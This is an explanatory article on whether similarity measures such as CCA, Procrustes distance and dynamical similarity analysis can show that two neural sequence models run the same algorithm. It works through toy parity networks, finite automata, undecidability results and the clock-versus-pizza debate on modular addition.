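# Representational and Dynamical Similarity Measures: Can They Show That Two Sequence Models Run the Same Algorithm?

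## Population codes and the missing match between units

Representational and dynamical similarity measures compare the internal activity of two neural networks on the same inputs and return a score. An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, each of which computes one number, its activity, from the numbers that other units pass to it. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network does a task well. Neuroscientists use the same measures to compare recordings from brains with one another and with artificial networks. Much of this work is done in the hope that a good score is evidence that two networks which solve the same task use the same algorithm.

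Outputs alone cannot show that two models run the same algorithm. For example, two small networks, P and Q, might both read a string of zeros and ones and output, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. P stores only whether the count is even or odd, while Q stores the count modulo 4 (the remainder after division by four) and derives even or odd from it. Their outputs match on every input string, even though they store different information. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain that different outputs imply different activity at some layer, unless the last layer alone accounts for the difference, but similar outputs can come from quite different internal activity. Comparing algorithms therefore requires looking at the units, and the units of one network usually have no obvious counterparts in the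 other.

### Sequence models and their states

P and Q are sequence models, networks that process a series of items such as digits, words or sensor readings. The oldest common kind is the recurrent network. It carries a vector of activity, its state, from one step to the next, and computes each new state from the old one and the current input:

hₜ = φ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the state, xₜ is the input, W and U are tables of connection strengths, b is a constant vector, and φ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. A state space model leaves φ out of this update, so the new state is a linear function of the old state and the input (hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ). It puts its nonlinear steps between layers instead. In some recent versions, A and B depend on the input.

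A transformer, the design behind most large language models, has no running summary of fixed size. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, the hidden state, which a stack of layers revises. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. The "neurons" of a language model are usually the individual coordinates inside the MLP, just after its nonlinear function. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. Researchers have some choice in what to count as a transformer's state, and they often use the hidden states at one layer.

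In all these cases, the comparison starts from the same kind of data. The experimenter runs both networks on the same inputs and records every unit at every step. This gives an activation matrix for each network, with one row per input or time step and one column per unit. Each row is a state of the network, and each column is the complete record of one unit.

### A rotated code

Suppose P needs one unit, which is 1 for even and −1 for odd, and Q has two units, which together place the count at one of four points on a circle. Now add Q′, a copy of Q in which every state has turned by 45 degrees around the centre. The activation matrices, side by side, are these:

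| Ones so far | P | Q, unit 1 | Q, unit 2 | Q′, unit 1 | Q′, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

In Q, unit 1 alone distinguishes even counts from odd ones, since it is zero exactly when the count is odd. In Q′, neither unit alone is enough, because both always have the same magnitude and each is positive for one even count and one odd count. The count is even when the two units have the same sign and odd when their signs differ. This is a population code, in which the joint activity of multiple units carries information that no single unit does.

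The units of Q have no clear counterparts in Q′, because each unit of Q correlates equally strongly with every unit of Q′, at 0.71 or −0.71. The four states still lie exactly as far apart as before the rotation, and a next layer that reverses it will produce the same outputs. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives a realistic example. Many of the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, are edge detectors. After a random rotation, hardly any edge detectors remain, although the population's activity (before the nonlinear function) keeps its shape.

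Real networks are less free to rotate than this suggests. The function φ acts along the axes of individual units, and Khosla and Williams think this may favour some axes over others. They tested this on image classifiers by gradually rotating one network's activity away from its own axes and measuring how well its units matched those of a second network. The match got steadily worse, even when the two networks differed in architecture or training data. Training therefore pulls units towards similar roles, at least in these networks.

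Units in two networks can match better than chance even though most of them have no close counterpart. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared five copies of one small language model, identical in design but trained independently. It counted a neuron as universal if its best correlation with a neuron in another copy was at least 0.5 higher than the best it could reach when that copy's layer was randomly rotated. At the last checkpoint examined, 5.7% of neurons passed. The share was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6. Switching off all the neurons that passed nevertheless changed the model's predictions much more than switching off all the rest.

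### Networks without a common list of parts

When the designs differ, it is unclear even what pairing their units would mean. P has one unit and Q has two, so at least one unit of Q must share a partner or have none. Khosla and Williams show that matching each unit to its most similar counterpart and averaging the correlations is misleading. In their example, two three-unit networks with nothing in common score 0 against each other, but both score a perfect 1 against a six-unit network. With this method, a wide enough network will seem similar to almost any other.

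Differences in architecture also make units harder to match. A recurrent network reuses one set of units at every step, while a transformer has separate neurons in every layer, and neither design determines which layer corresponds to which step of the recurrent computation. Even the rows of the activation matrices can fail to line up, because two language models may split the same sentence into different tokens. Dravid and colleagues therefore first had to divide the text at the boundaries both models share and average the activity within each piece.

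Dravid and colleagues searched for pairs of neurons that are each other's closest match, across models with between about 40 thousand and 2 million neurons. The number of such pairs grew as the neuron count raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a model with ten times as many neurons has only three to five times as many matches, so the matched share falls by half or more. Their explanation is that a neuron that mostly follows one feature of the data needed by both models will behave alike in both, while a neuron that mixes many features can mix them differently in every network. This explanation rests on an idealised model, but they measured the decline directly and found it in vision models too.

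Researchers now disagree about how common mixed neurons are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) estimates from preliminary audits of one language model that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reported that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 and the smallest 14,000, though the larger number is a smaller share of the model's neurons.

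Even if Cammarata is right that neurons within one model are readable, that would not give a match between the neurons of two models. In Cammarata's own account of image models, a small network has one neuron for cars in general, and a larger one has many neurons for particular kinds of car. All of these neurons are easy to interpret, but they do not match one to one. The same is true of P and Q. The unit of P means "even so far", and the first unit of Q separates a count of 0 from a count of 2, but their correlation over the four rows of the table is exactly zero.

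Matching neurons across networks by their role is also difficult. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, characterises a neuron by its role, meaning which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. That seems a better description than a list of the texts that activate it. But this role is a position in one network's wiring, and finding the same position in another network would require already knowing which of the surrounding neurons correspond.

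### The mathematics of whole populations

The alternative is to give up on pairs and compare whole activation matrices. This takes only a little linear algebra.

Centring means subtracting each column's average from that column, so that every unit has mean zero. It removes constant offsets, which rarely matter. The columns of P and Q in the table are already centred. The centred states form a cloud around the origin. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud spreads most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. In large networks, a modest number of components often accounts for nearly all the spread, and researchers may drop the others as noise.

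A linear map replaces each unit with a weighted sum of the old ones, which amounts to multiplying the activation matrix X by another matrix. The map is orthogonal if that matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, where Rᵀ is R with rows and columns exchanged and I is the matrix that changes nothing. Orthogonal maps are the rotations and reflections, including any reordering of the units. They preserve all distances and angles between states. A general invertible linear map is any linear map that another one can undo, and it may also stretch and shear. If we stretch the first axis of Q tenfold, the counts 0 and 2 end up 20 apart while 1 and 3 stay 2 apart. This changes the shape, but we can still recover every original state.

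The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm of the difference between two matrices measures how far apart they are. Q and Q′ both have norm 2, and their difference has norm 1.53, which drops to zero once we rotate Q′ back by 45 degrees. If one network has fewer units, researchers often add columns of zeros to its matrix, as *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) does for one of its measures.

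If a matrix A turns each state into the next, its eigenvalues describe the motion. An eigenvector of A is a direction that A only multiplies by a number, and that number is the eigenvalue, λ. Activity along that direction shrinks if the size of λ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Complex eigenvalues, which come in pairs when the entries of A are real, describe rotation, and the angle of λ gives the turn per step. When our networks receive a run of ones, the state of P changes sign at each step, so its eigenvalue is −1. The state of Q makes a quarter turn at each step, so its eigenvalues are i and −i, where i is the square root of −1. Q′ has the same eigenvalues as Q. In general, relabeling the states by any invertible linear map M changes the rule from A to M⁻¹AM, where M⁻¹ undoes M, and leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

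### What a measure ignores

Whether Q′ counts as the same as Q depends on the measure. The two differ under a score that permits only a reordering of units, but they are identical under one that permits rotations. Under a score that permits every invertible linear map, the stretched copy of Q is also identical to Q. The changes that leave a score the same are its invariances, and for most purposes they define it. Klabunde and colleagues require a measure to be invariant to exactly those changes under which we would call two sets of activity equivalent. A measure with too few invariances makes a mere rotation look like a real difference, while one with too many misses real differences no matter how much data is collected.

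No choice of which transformations to ignore is neutral. Klabunde and colleagues record the argument that a measure should ignore all invertible linear maps because the next layer could undo any of them, but also the objection that training is sensitive to such maps. They also mention word representations in which each axis runs between two opposites, such as "bright" and "dark", so that even a rotation destroys the meaning of the axes.

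The measures fall into two families. The first, geometric measures, compares the arrangement of states. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and Procrustes distance align one network's states with the other's, whereas representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare tables of distances or similarities between the responses within each network. Shuffling the rows of both activation matrices in the same way changes none of these scores, so they don't depend on which state follows which. This hardly matters for a network that classifies single photographs, but it means the scores don't capture the rule that produces a sequence model's next state.

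Dynamical measures try to compare that rule. They use the recorded activity to estimate how each state leads to the next, then compare the two estimates. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) is the central example. Such a measure could distinguish P from Q by their eigenvalues without matching units. However, it has its own invariances, and its result depends on how well the estimate captures the true rule.

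In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* (2026), Alex Williams, a co-author of the soft matching work, cites a review that found well over 30 similarity measures in use. Some are closely related but have different names. Others measure different things. A regression score measures how well one network's activity predicts the other's, so it can be high in one direction and low in the reverse, while CKA and Procrustes distance are symmetric. Williams thinks it is too much to expect one number to capture how similar two such systems are, and he urges researchers to report several. One practical reason, which Wu and colleagues point out, is that different measures can lead to qualitatively different conclusions about which systems are alike.

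## What it could mean for two networks to run the same algorithm

Whether a similarity score is evidence of a shared algorithm depends on what counts as the same algorithm, and computer scientists have no agreed definition. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no precise definition can match the intuitive notion. People can disagree even about a case as familiar as Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid's own version used repeated subtraction, while the usual modern version uses division and takes fewer steps. Most mathematicians would call both Euclid's algorithm, but there are also good reasons to call them different algorithms.

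Whether two programs count as running the same algorithm can also depend on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose one program processes the output of another. The computer can store the whole intermediate result or recompute each character whenever the receiving program needs it. Storing is faster, but recomputing takes less memory. This choice may be an implementation detail on a large machine, but on a small one it may determine whether the program can run.

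Small changes can also add up to a different algorithm. The sorting algorithm quicksort picks one element of a list, the pivot, and divides the rest into smaller and larger elements. Some versions use the median of three elements as the first pivot. Using five elements instead of three hardly seems to create a new algorithm, nor does using seven instead of five. But if the number keeps growing, the program eventually starts by finding the median of the whole list, which is practically as hard as sorting it. A relation that divides programs into classes must be transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The intuitive notion of "the same algorithm" doesn't seem to be transitive. A similarity score with a pass mark has the same problem, since A can be close to B and B close to C while A and C are too far apart to pass.

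Blass and colleagues conclude that different purposes call for different notions of sameness, much as Gurevich and Huggins (1998) had suggested in *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*. For neural networks, this means choosing a notion of sameness before asking whether a given measure tracks it.

### The two networks in full

Let c be the number of ones so far, modulo 4. The states of P and Q are:

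P: (−1)ᶜ

Q: (cos πc/2, sin πc/2, g(−1)ᶜ)

The first two units of Q represent the circle from the earlier table. A new third unit holds the parity (even or odd) of the count, multiplied by an adjustable gain g ≥ 0. When g = 0, this unit is always zero and Q is the same as before. Q outputs the square of its first unit minus the square of its second. This gives 1 for even counts and −1 for odd ones, so P and Q give identical outputs on every string at every gain.

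As before, a one flips the sign of P's state and rotates Q's circle by a quarter turn. It also flips the sign of Q's third unit. A zero leaves both networks' states unchanged.

The gain changes the distances between Q's states but not what Q computes. At gain 10, states with the same parity are 2 apart and states with different parity are about 20 apart, so the four states form two tight pairs that resemble the two states of P. The third unit then accounts for 99% of the variance. A researcher who dropped the smaller principal components as noise would discard the count modulo 4, which Q uses to compute its output.

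### Candidate meanings, from weak to strong

In the weakest sense, two networks run the same algorithm if they give the same output for every input. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics defines equivalence this way in its entry *Algorithms, equivalence of*, though the definition can also include the history of the computation. P and Q are the same in this weakest sense.

A stronger meaning is that one system is a merged version of the other. This holds if we can group the larger system's states so that all members of a group give the same output, and each input sends all of them to the same next group. In Q, we can pair count 0 with count 2, and count 1 with count 3. An input of one moves Q from either pair to the other, and a zero keeps it in the same pair, so the pairs behave like the two states of P. Someone interested only in parity could reasonably say that Q runs P's algorithm with some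 redundant detail. The relation is one-way, and some networks are not related in either direction. For example, a network that counts modulo 4 and one that counts modulo 6 both merge into P, but neither is a merged version of the other.

Conjugacy requires a match with nothing merged. Suppose one system moves its state by a rule F and another by a rule G, and let h translate states of the first into states of the second. The two systems are conjugate if h is one-to-one, reaches every state of the second system, and satisfies

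h∘F = G∘h

In words, taking a step and then translating gives the same result as translating and then taking a step. If the networks take inputs, each input symbol has its own F and G, but one h must work for all of them. Matching states must also give the same output. If h can send several states to one, the same equation describes merging states. P and Q are not conjugate, because four states cannot be matched one-to-one with two. Q at gain 0 and Q at gain 1 are conjugate, since h(x, y, z) = (x, y, x² − y²) supplies the value of the silent third unit.

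For systems with a continuous range of states, mathematicians usually ask for topological conjugacy, in which h and its inverse are continuous. Topologically conjugate systems can still decay at different rates. For example, halving a positive number at every step is topologically conjugate to dividing it by three. The translation is h(x) = x¹·⁵⁸⁵, because 2 to the power 1.585 is 3. The two rules have eigenvalues 1/2 and 1/3, so a nonlinear relabelling can change eigenvalues, although an invertible linear one cannot.

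A stricter definition requires h to be an invertible linear map. Q and its rotated copy Q′ meet this requirement, but Q at gain 0 and Q at gain 1 do not, because the four states lie in a plane at gain 0 and span three dimensions at gain 1. If an invertible linear map matches the states of two recurrent networks at every step of every string, it also carries one network's rule into the other's on those states, so the networks are conjugate on them. A match at one step or on a sample of inputs does not guarantee conjugacy.

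It is harder to say what a linear map in only one direction shows about whether two networks run the same algorithm. At any gain g above zero, dividing Q's third unit by g gives the state of P. At gain zero, no linear map can do this. Counts 0 and 2 have opposite states in Q, so a linear map would send them to opposite values, but P has the same state for both because both are even. P is therefore a merged version of Q at every gain, but a linear readout of Q's state only when the gain is above zero.

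Another option is to compare causal models. A causal model lists variables and how each depends on the others, so it predicts what will happen if someone sets a variable by hand. Two networks share a causal model if intervening on parts of each network has the effects the model predicts. Research on causal abstraction studies when this holds. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes a related approach, testing whether two networks share an interpretation without first interpreting either.

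| Meaning of "same" | P and Q | Q at gain 0 and at gain 1 | Q and Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outputs on every string | yes | yes | yes |
| One is a merged version of the other | yes | yes | yes |
| Conjugate | no | yes | yes |
| Invertible linear map between states | no | no | yes |
| Same causal model, with parity as its variable | yes | yes | yes |
| Same causal model, with the count modulo 4 as its variable | no | yes | yes |

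The first four rows are ordered from weak to strong. Causal models have no fixed place in that order, because whether two networks count as running the same algorithm depends on how much detail the causal model includes. Interventions can also put a network into states it would never reach on its own. For example, one version of P might correct a state of 0.9 back to 1, while another leaves it at 0.9. The two versions are conjugate on the states they normally visit, but they respond differently when an intervention sets the state to 0.9.

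Blass and colleagues also discuss a stricter relation, behavioural equivalence, which requires the same states, starting states and rule, with no translation. Even renaming a program's variables is enough to violate it, and they consider it too strict to capture the intuitive notion of two algorithms being the same.

### Soundness and completeness

A certificate is a result that establishes, under stated assumptions, that two networks are the same in one chosen sense. It should be sound, meaning that any two networks that pass the test are the same in that sense, and complete, meaning that any two networks that are the same in that sense will pass it.

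Many simple tests meet only one of these demands. If the chosen sense is conjugacy, comparing the outputs on every string is complete but unsound, since P and Q pass without being conjugate. Checking that every unit has identical activity on every string is sound but incomplete, since Q and Q′ fail although they are conjugate. A measure with too few invariances is incomplete, and one with too many is unsound. A complete but unsound test is still useful, because failing it proves that two networks differ.

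### Finite automata as the exact case

Computer scientists can settle one of these questions completely for finite automata. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol, and an output for each state. Automaton P has two states, and automaton Q has four.

Any such automaton has a smallest equivalent, which we can find by merging states that give the same outputs whatever input follows. An algorithm for this first groups states with the same output, then repeatedly splits any group whose members go to different groups on the same symbol, until no group needs splitting. For Q, the starting groups are {0, 2} and {1, 3}. Neither needs splitting, so the minimal automaton has two states and is the same as P.

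The minimal automaton is unique up to renaming its states, so two automata have the same minimal automaton exactly when they give the same outputs on every string. Having the same minimal automaton is therefore equivalent to the weakest meaning. This criterion cannot distinguish P from Q, because they differ only before merging, when one has two states and the other has four.

As a test of outputs, it is conclusive. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that a computer can check the equivalence of deterministic automata in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of their size. If two automata with m and n states agree on every string shorter than m + n, they agree on all strings, so for P and Q it is enough to check the 63 strings of at most five digits, including the empty string. This guarantee requires a known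 limit on the number of states, and a trained network does not come with one.

### Hidden states that merge during training

Recurrent networks can learn something close to a finite automaton. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks on the parity task that P and Q solve. They trained one, with a single layer of 100 units, on every string of up to ten digits. At intervals during training, they recorded its state after each string, merged states that were within a small distance of each other, and drew the resulting automaton.

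The automaton began with few states and then grew into a tree with a separate branch for every training string. At this stage the network was memorising. As its training error approached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state and the automaton was finite. The network then became accurate on strings far longer than those in training, up to 10,000 digits in the tests.

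The proposed explanation is that nearby states produce nearby outputs. If two nearby states should produce the same future outputs and one already does, moving the other closer to it reduces the error. In a simplified model of training, two states merge only if they agree on all future outputs. Merging also requires that the strings leading to the states are long enough, the training set is large enough and the initial weights are small enough. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output.

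But many pairs that could have merged did not, so the final automaton had far more than two states. It took a standard minimisation algorithm to reduce it to the two-state version. The trained network was more like Q than P because it kept distinctions the task did not require. Van Rossem and Saxe infer that different animals may likewise learn different but equivalent versions of an algorithm. A comparison of two networks that differ in this way could find real differences between their states even though their minimal automata are identical.

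A one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo a fixed number gave a different result. Its hidden states showed no clear pattern of merging, although its attention patterns did split and then merge. Because the task was different too, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the architecture. More fundamentally, a transformer has no recurrent rule that could send a merged state back to an earlier one and so close the automaton's loops.

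### Limits on deciding equivalence

The automaton that van Rossem and Saxe extracted depends on treating close states as equal, which is safe only if the small differences never grow. An exact and general test would be better, but in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved that none exists for a broad class of networks, recurrent language models that use ReLU. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a network is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton. These models assign a weight to every string, and ReLU is a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

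The proof uses the fact that a recurrent network with unlimited numerical precision can simulate any computer program. Marzouk and de la Higuera construct a network that matches a one-state automaton for as long as the simulated program keeps running. The network and the automaton are equivalent exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

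Limiting the question helps only partly. Comparing only strings up to a given length is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. If the network's weights form a proper probability distribution, an algorithm can decide whether any string's probability differs from the automaton's by more than a chosen tolerance. It checks strings until the remaining ones have too little probability in either model to differ by that much. With a length limit, this problem is NP-hard even for networks with finite precision, so no efficient method is known for all cases.

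These are worst-case results, so it can still be possible to prove that a particular small network computes parity. But no computable score can be both sound and complete for all ReLU recurrent networks, even if it only tests whether two networks produce the same outputs. Finite precision makes the number of states finite, but this helps little in practice because a layer of 100 units with 32-bit numbers has up to 2³²⁰⁰ possible states.

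### Clock and pizza

Modular addition is the best-known case in which researchers disagree about whether trained networks share an algorithm. A network receives two numbers a and b and must return the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. It gives each candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and chooses the answer with the highest score. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared small transformers trained on this task with p = 59. One was a standard transformer, and the other had constant attention, which always gave a and b equal weight.

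Both networks place the numbers around circles. The number a sits at angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the frequency k is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. The clock algorithm adds the two angles. On a clock face with p = 12 and k = 1, the numbers 8 and 6 sit at 240 and 180 degrees. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60, the position of 2. To add angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of the two points, and attention makes this possible.

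The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 240 and 180 degrees lies at 210 degrees, inside the circle. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees again, so the answer is 2. If the numbers are more than half a circle apart, the midpoint falls on the opposite side of the centre from the average of their angles. Doubling turns this 180-degree difference into a full circle, so the answer is still correct. This method needs only an absolute value, which ReLU units can easily compute.

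The resulting logits differ by one factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face, because their midpoint is the centre and so has no direction. A network can compensate by combining circles with different frequencies. Zhong and colleagues found that the constant-attention network reached 32.8% accuracy when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three. The standard transformer reached 100% with three.

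Two measurements separated the networks. The first compares how the logits respond to small changes in each input's vector. These responses were 99% similar in the constant-attention network and 33% similar in the standard transformer. Multiplication should make them differ. The second measurement ranges from 0, if the correct answer's logit depends only on a − b, to 1, if a − b explains none of its variation. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. In the constant-attention network, with single circles isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

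Even the weakest meaning of sameness, having the same outputs, is ambiguous here. The two networks choose the same numbers but their logits differ, so their outputs are the same only if "output" means the chosen number and not the whole list of logits.

Later work made the contrast less clear. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) observe that the logits of supposed pizza networks are closer overall to the clock formula. They attribute this to additional frequencies, each twice a main one, which compensate where the pizza algorithm fails. They also explain how the ReLU units double the angle. The units' phases are evenly spread, and their summed contributions approximate an integral proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) find similarly spread phases in two-layer networks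 and describe the sum as a majority vote in which the errors of individual units cancel. The two descriptions are compatible, so different accounts of modular addition may describe the same algorithm.

### The approximate Chinese remainder account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza are two implementations of a single, more abstract algorithm. This algorithm is modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its remainder modulo 91. If the first two remainders are 3 and 10, the remainder modulo 91 is 10.

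A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the theorem does not apply directly. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. On a circle with frequency 17, the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52, because 17 × 7 is 119, which is 1 modulo 59. A unit with this frequency responds to a run of neighbours, such as 52, 0, 7 and 14, which they call an approximate coset. Each frequency gives high scores to a different set of answers that includes the correct one, so the correct answer has the highest total. They prove that, if units follow sine waves, a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to put the correct answer clearly ahead of the others.

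They tested this on transformers and plain multilayer perceptrons with one to four layers. Sine waves fitted the first-layer units well in every architecture, and replacing units with the fitted curves usually preserved accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The account therefore makes predictions that would fail for a network that had memorised a table of answers.

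However, the shared algorithm is only a template in which the network uses a few frequencies and gives its units phases that pick out sets containing the answer. It doesn't specify how the network combines a and b, which is where clock and pizza differ. Similarly, P and Q are the same if we describe them by parity and different if we describe them by the count modulo 4. McCracken and colleagues accept this kind of difference and compare it to implementing one search algorithm with different data structures.

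The assumption about sine waves may also be too simple. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that multilayer perceptrons with ReLU units learned input weights closer to square waves than sine waves, although each had a dominant frequency and the phases lined up as expected. Networks trained with many wrong labels largely kept this pattern but failed to generalise. Idealised networks built from their phases reached 95.8% accuracy, while the trained networks themselves scored 0.40%. If that pattern is the algorithm, two networks can share an algorithm and still give different outputs.

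A follow-up with several of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that clock and pizza networks have the same internal geometry, and that the clock algorithm does not arise in practice. The team grouped first-layer units by frequency and examined each group's activity before the ReLU. In both kinds of network, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the states formed the disc that the pizza algorithm predicts. The same was true of trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published, including a supposed clock. Across hundreds of networks, the two kinds barely differed in which input pairs activated their units most strongly.

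When networks received a and b as separate, concatenated vectors, their states instead formed a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat these networks as part of the same family because a linear map flattens the torus into the disc. Like the map from Q to P, this map works in one direction only, because it loses the separate positions of a and b.

Part of this dispute is about the level of description, and choosing a definition would settle that part. Whether any trained network adds angles by multiplication is a question of fact, and the shared disc is strong evidence that the first layer does not. The disc alone does not explain why the response to small input changes was 99% symmetric in one network and 33% in the other, because that measurement covers the whole path from input to logit. The literature has not settled on one view. *The Discrete-Log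 Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites clock and pizza as evidence that one task has several algorithmic solutions, but also cites the Chinese remainder account as unifying them.

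## Aligning one network's states with another's: CCA and Procrustes distance

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and Procrustes distance both look for a linear map that carries one network's states onto another's, then measure how well the two sets of states match. CCA permits any invertible linear map, so it ignores stretching, while Procrustes distance permits only rotations and reflections. An exact match on every string would make two recurrent networks conjugate, but in practice the scores come from a sample of inputs and usually indicate a partial match, whose implications are much less clear.

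### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA starts from two centred activation matrices, X with p units and Y with q units, recorded on the same n inputs. Suppose p is no larger than q. CCA first finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. It then finds another pair of weighted sums with the highest possible correlation, but each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own network. This continues until X has no directions left, which gives p correlations between 0 and 1. The usual score is their average:

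(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Some researchers average the squared canonical correlations instead. Both averages are 1 when the smaller network's states are a linear function of the larger network's states. If the networks have equal numbers of units, this function is invertible unless some units are redundant.

A computer can find all the correlations at once. It first whitens each matrix, replacing the units with combinations that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This gives X̃ = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), and likewise Ỹ. The computer then takes the singular value decomposition of X̃ᵀỸ. This decomposition writes any matrix as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S has the non-negative singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The singular values of X̃ᵀỸ are the canonical correlations. Whitening makes CCA insensitive to stretching because it gives every direction the same variance.

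P has only one unit, so P and Q have a single canonical correlation. At any gain g above 0, Q's third unit is g times the state of P. CCA can rescale that unit by any factor, so the correlation is 1 even at a gain of 0.001. At gain 0, the third unit is silent and P is uncorrelated with the other two, so the correlation is 0, the lowest possible score.

This is a problem in real networks, where many low-variance directions contain mostly noise. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) tries to avoid it by applying CCA only to the largest principal components of each matrix, often as many as are needed to explain 99% of the variance. In Q, the third unit accounts for g²/(1 + g²) of the variance. Below a gain of about 0.1 this is less than 1%, so SVCCA discards the unit and the correlation with P drops from 1 to 0. At gain 10, SVCCA discards the circle instead. Q then matches P perfectly and has zero correlation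 with the gain-0 version of Q, even though Q is conjugate to that version and not to P.

Projection-weighted CCA keeps every direction but takes a weighted average of the correlations. The weight of ρᵢ is

αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

where hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of X's units, xⱼ is the activity of unit j, and the dot multiplies the two input by input and adds up the results. A direction that accounts for much of X's activity counts for more. Because the weights come from X alone, the score can change when the networks swap roles. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that squaring both the correlations and the dot products turns this score into that of an ordinary linear regression.

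Linear regression predicts one network's units from the other's and reports the share of variance that the best prediction explains:

R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

Predicting P from Q gives an R² of 1 at any gain above 0. Predicting Q from P gives g²/(1 + g²), which is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at gains of 0.5, 1 and 2, because parity doesn't help predict where a state lies on the circle. This asymmetry is useful because P is a merged version of Q, not the other way round. But at gain 10, predicting Q from P also gives an R² of 0.99, even though P still lacks the count modulo 4.

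### More units than data points

Measures that ignore every invertible linear map have a limitation that does not depend on noise. Kornblith and colleagues prove that no such measure can distinguish between networks that have at least as many units as there are inputs.

To prove this, suppose X and Y each have n rows, the same number of units (at least n), and rank n, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Add rows to each until they form square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. A measure that ignores invertible linear maps must give X and XA the same score against any third network, so it gives X and Y the same score too. Geometrically, some invertible linear map moves any n independent points to any other n independent points in the same space, so the measure can't depend on how the points are arranged.

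Centring removes one dimension, so n − 1 units are enough for centred data. P and Q already meet this condition, because there are four states to compare and Q has three independent units at any gain above 0. Every pattern of activity over the four counts is therefore a linear function of Q's state plus a constant. A single unit that responded only to a count of 3 would also score 1 against Q, although it has little to do with parity. Longer strings would not help, because they lead back to the same four states.

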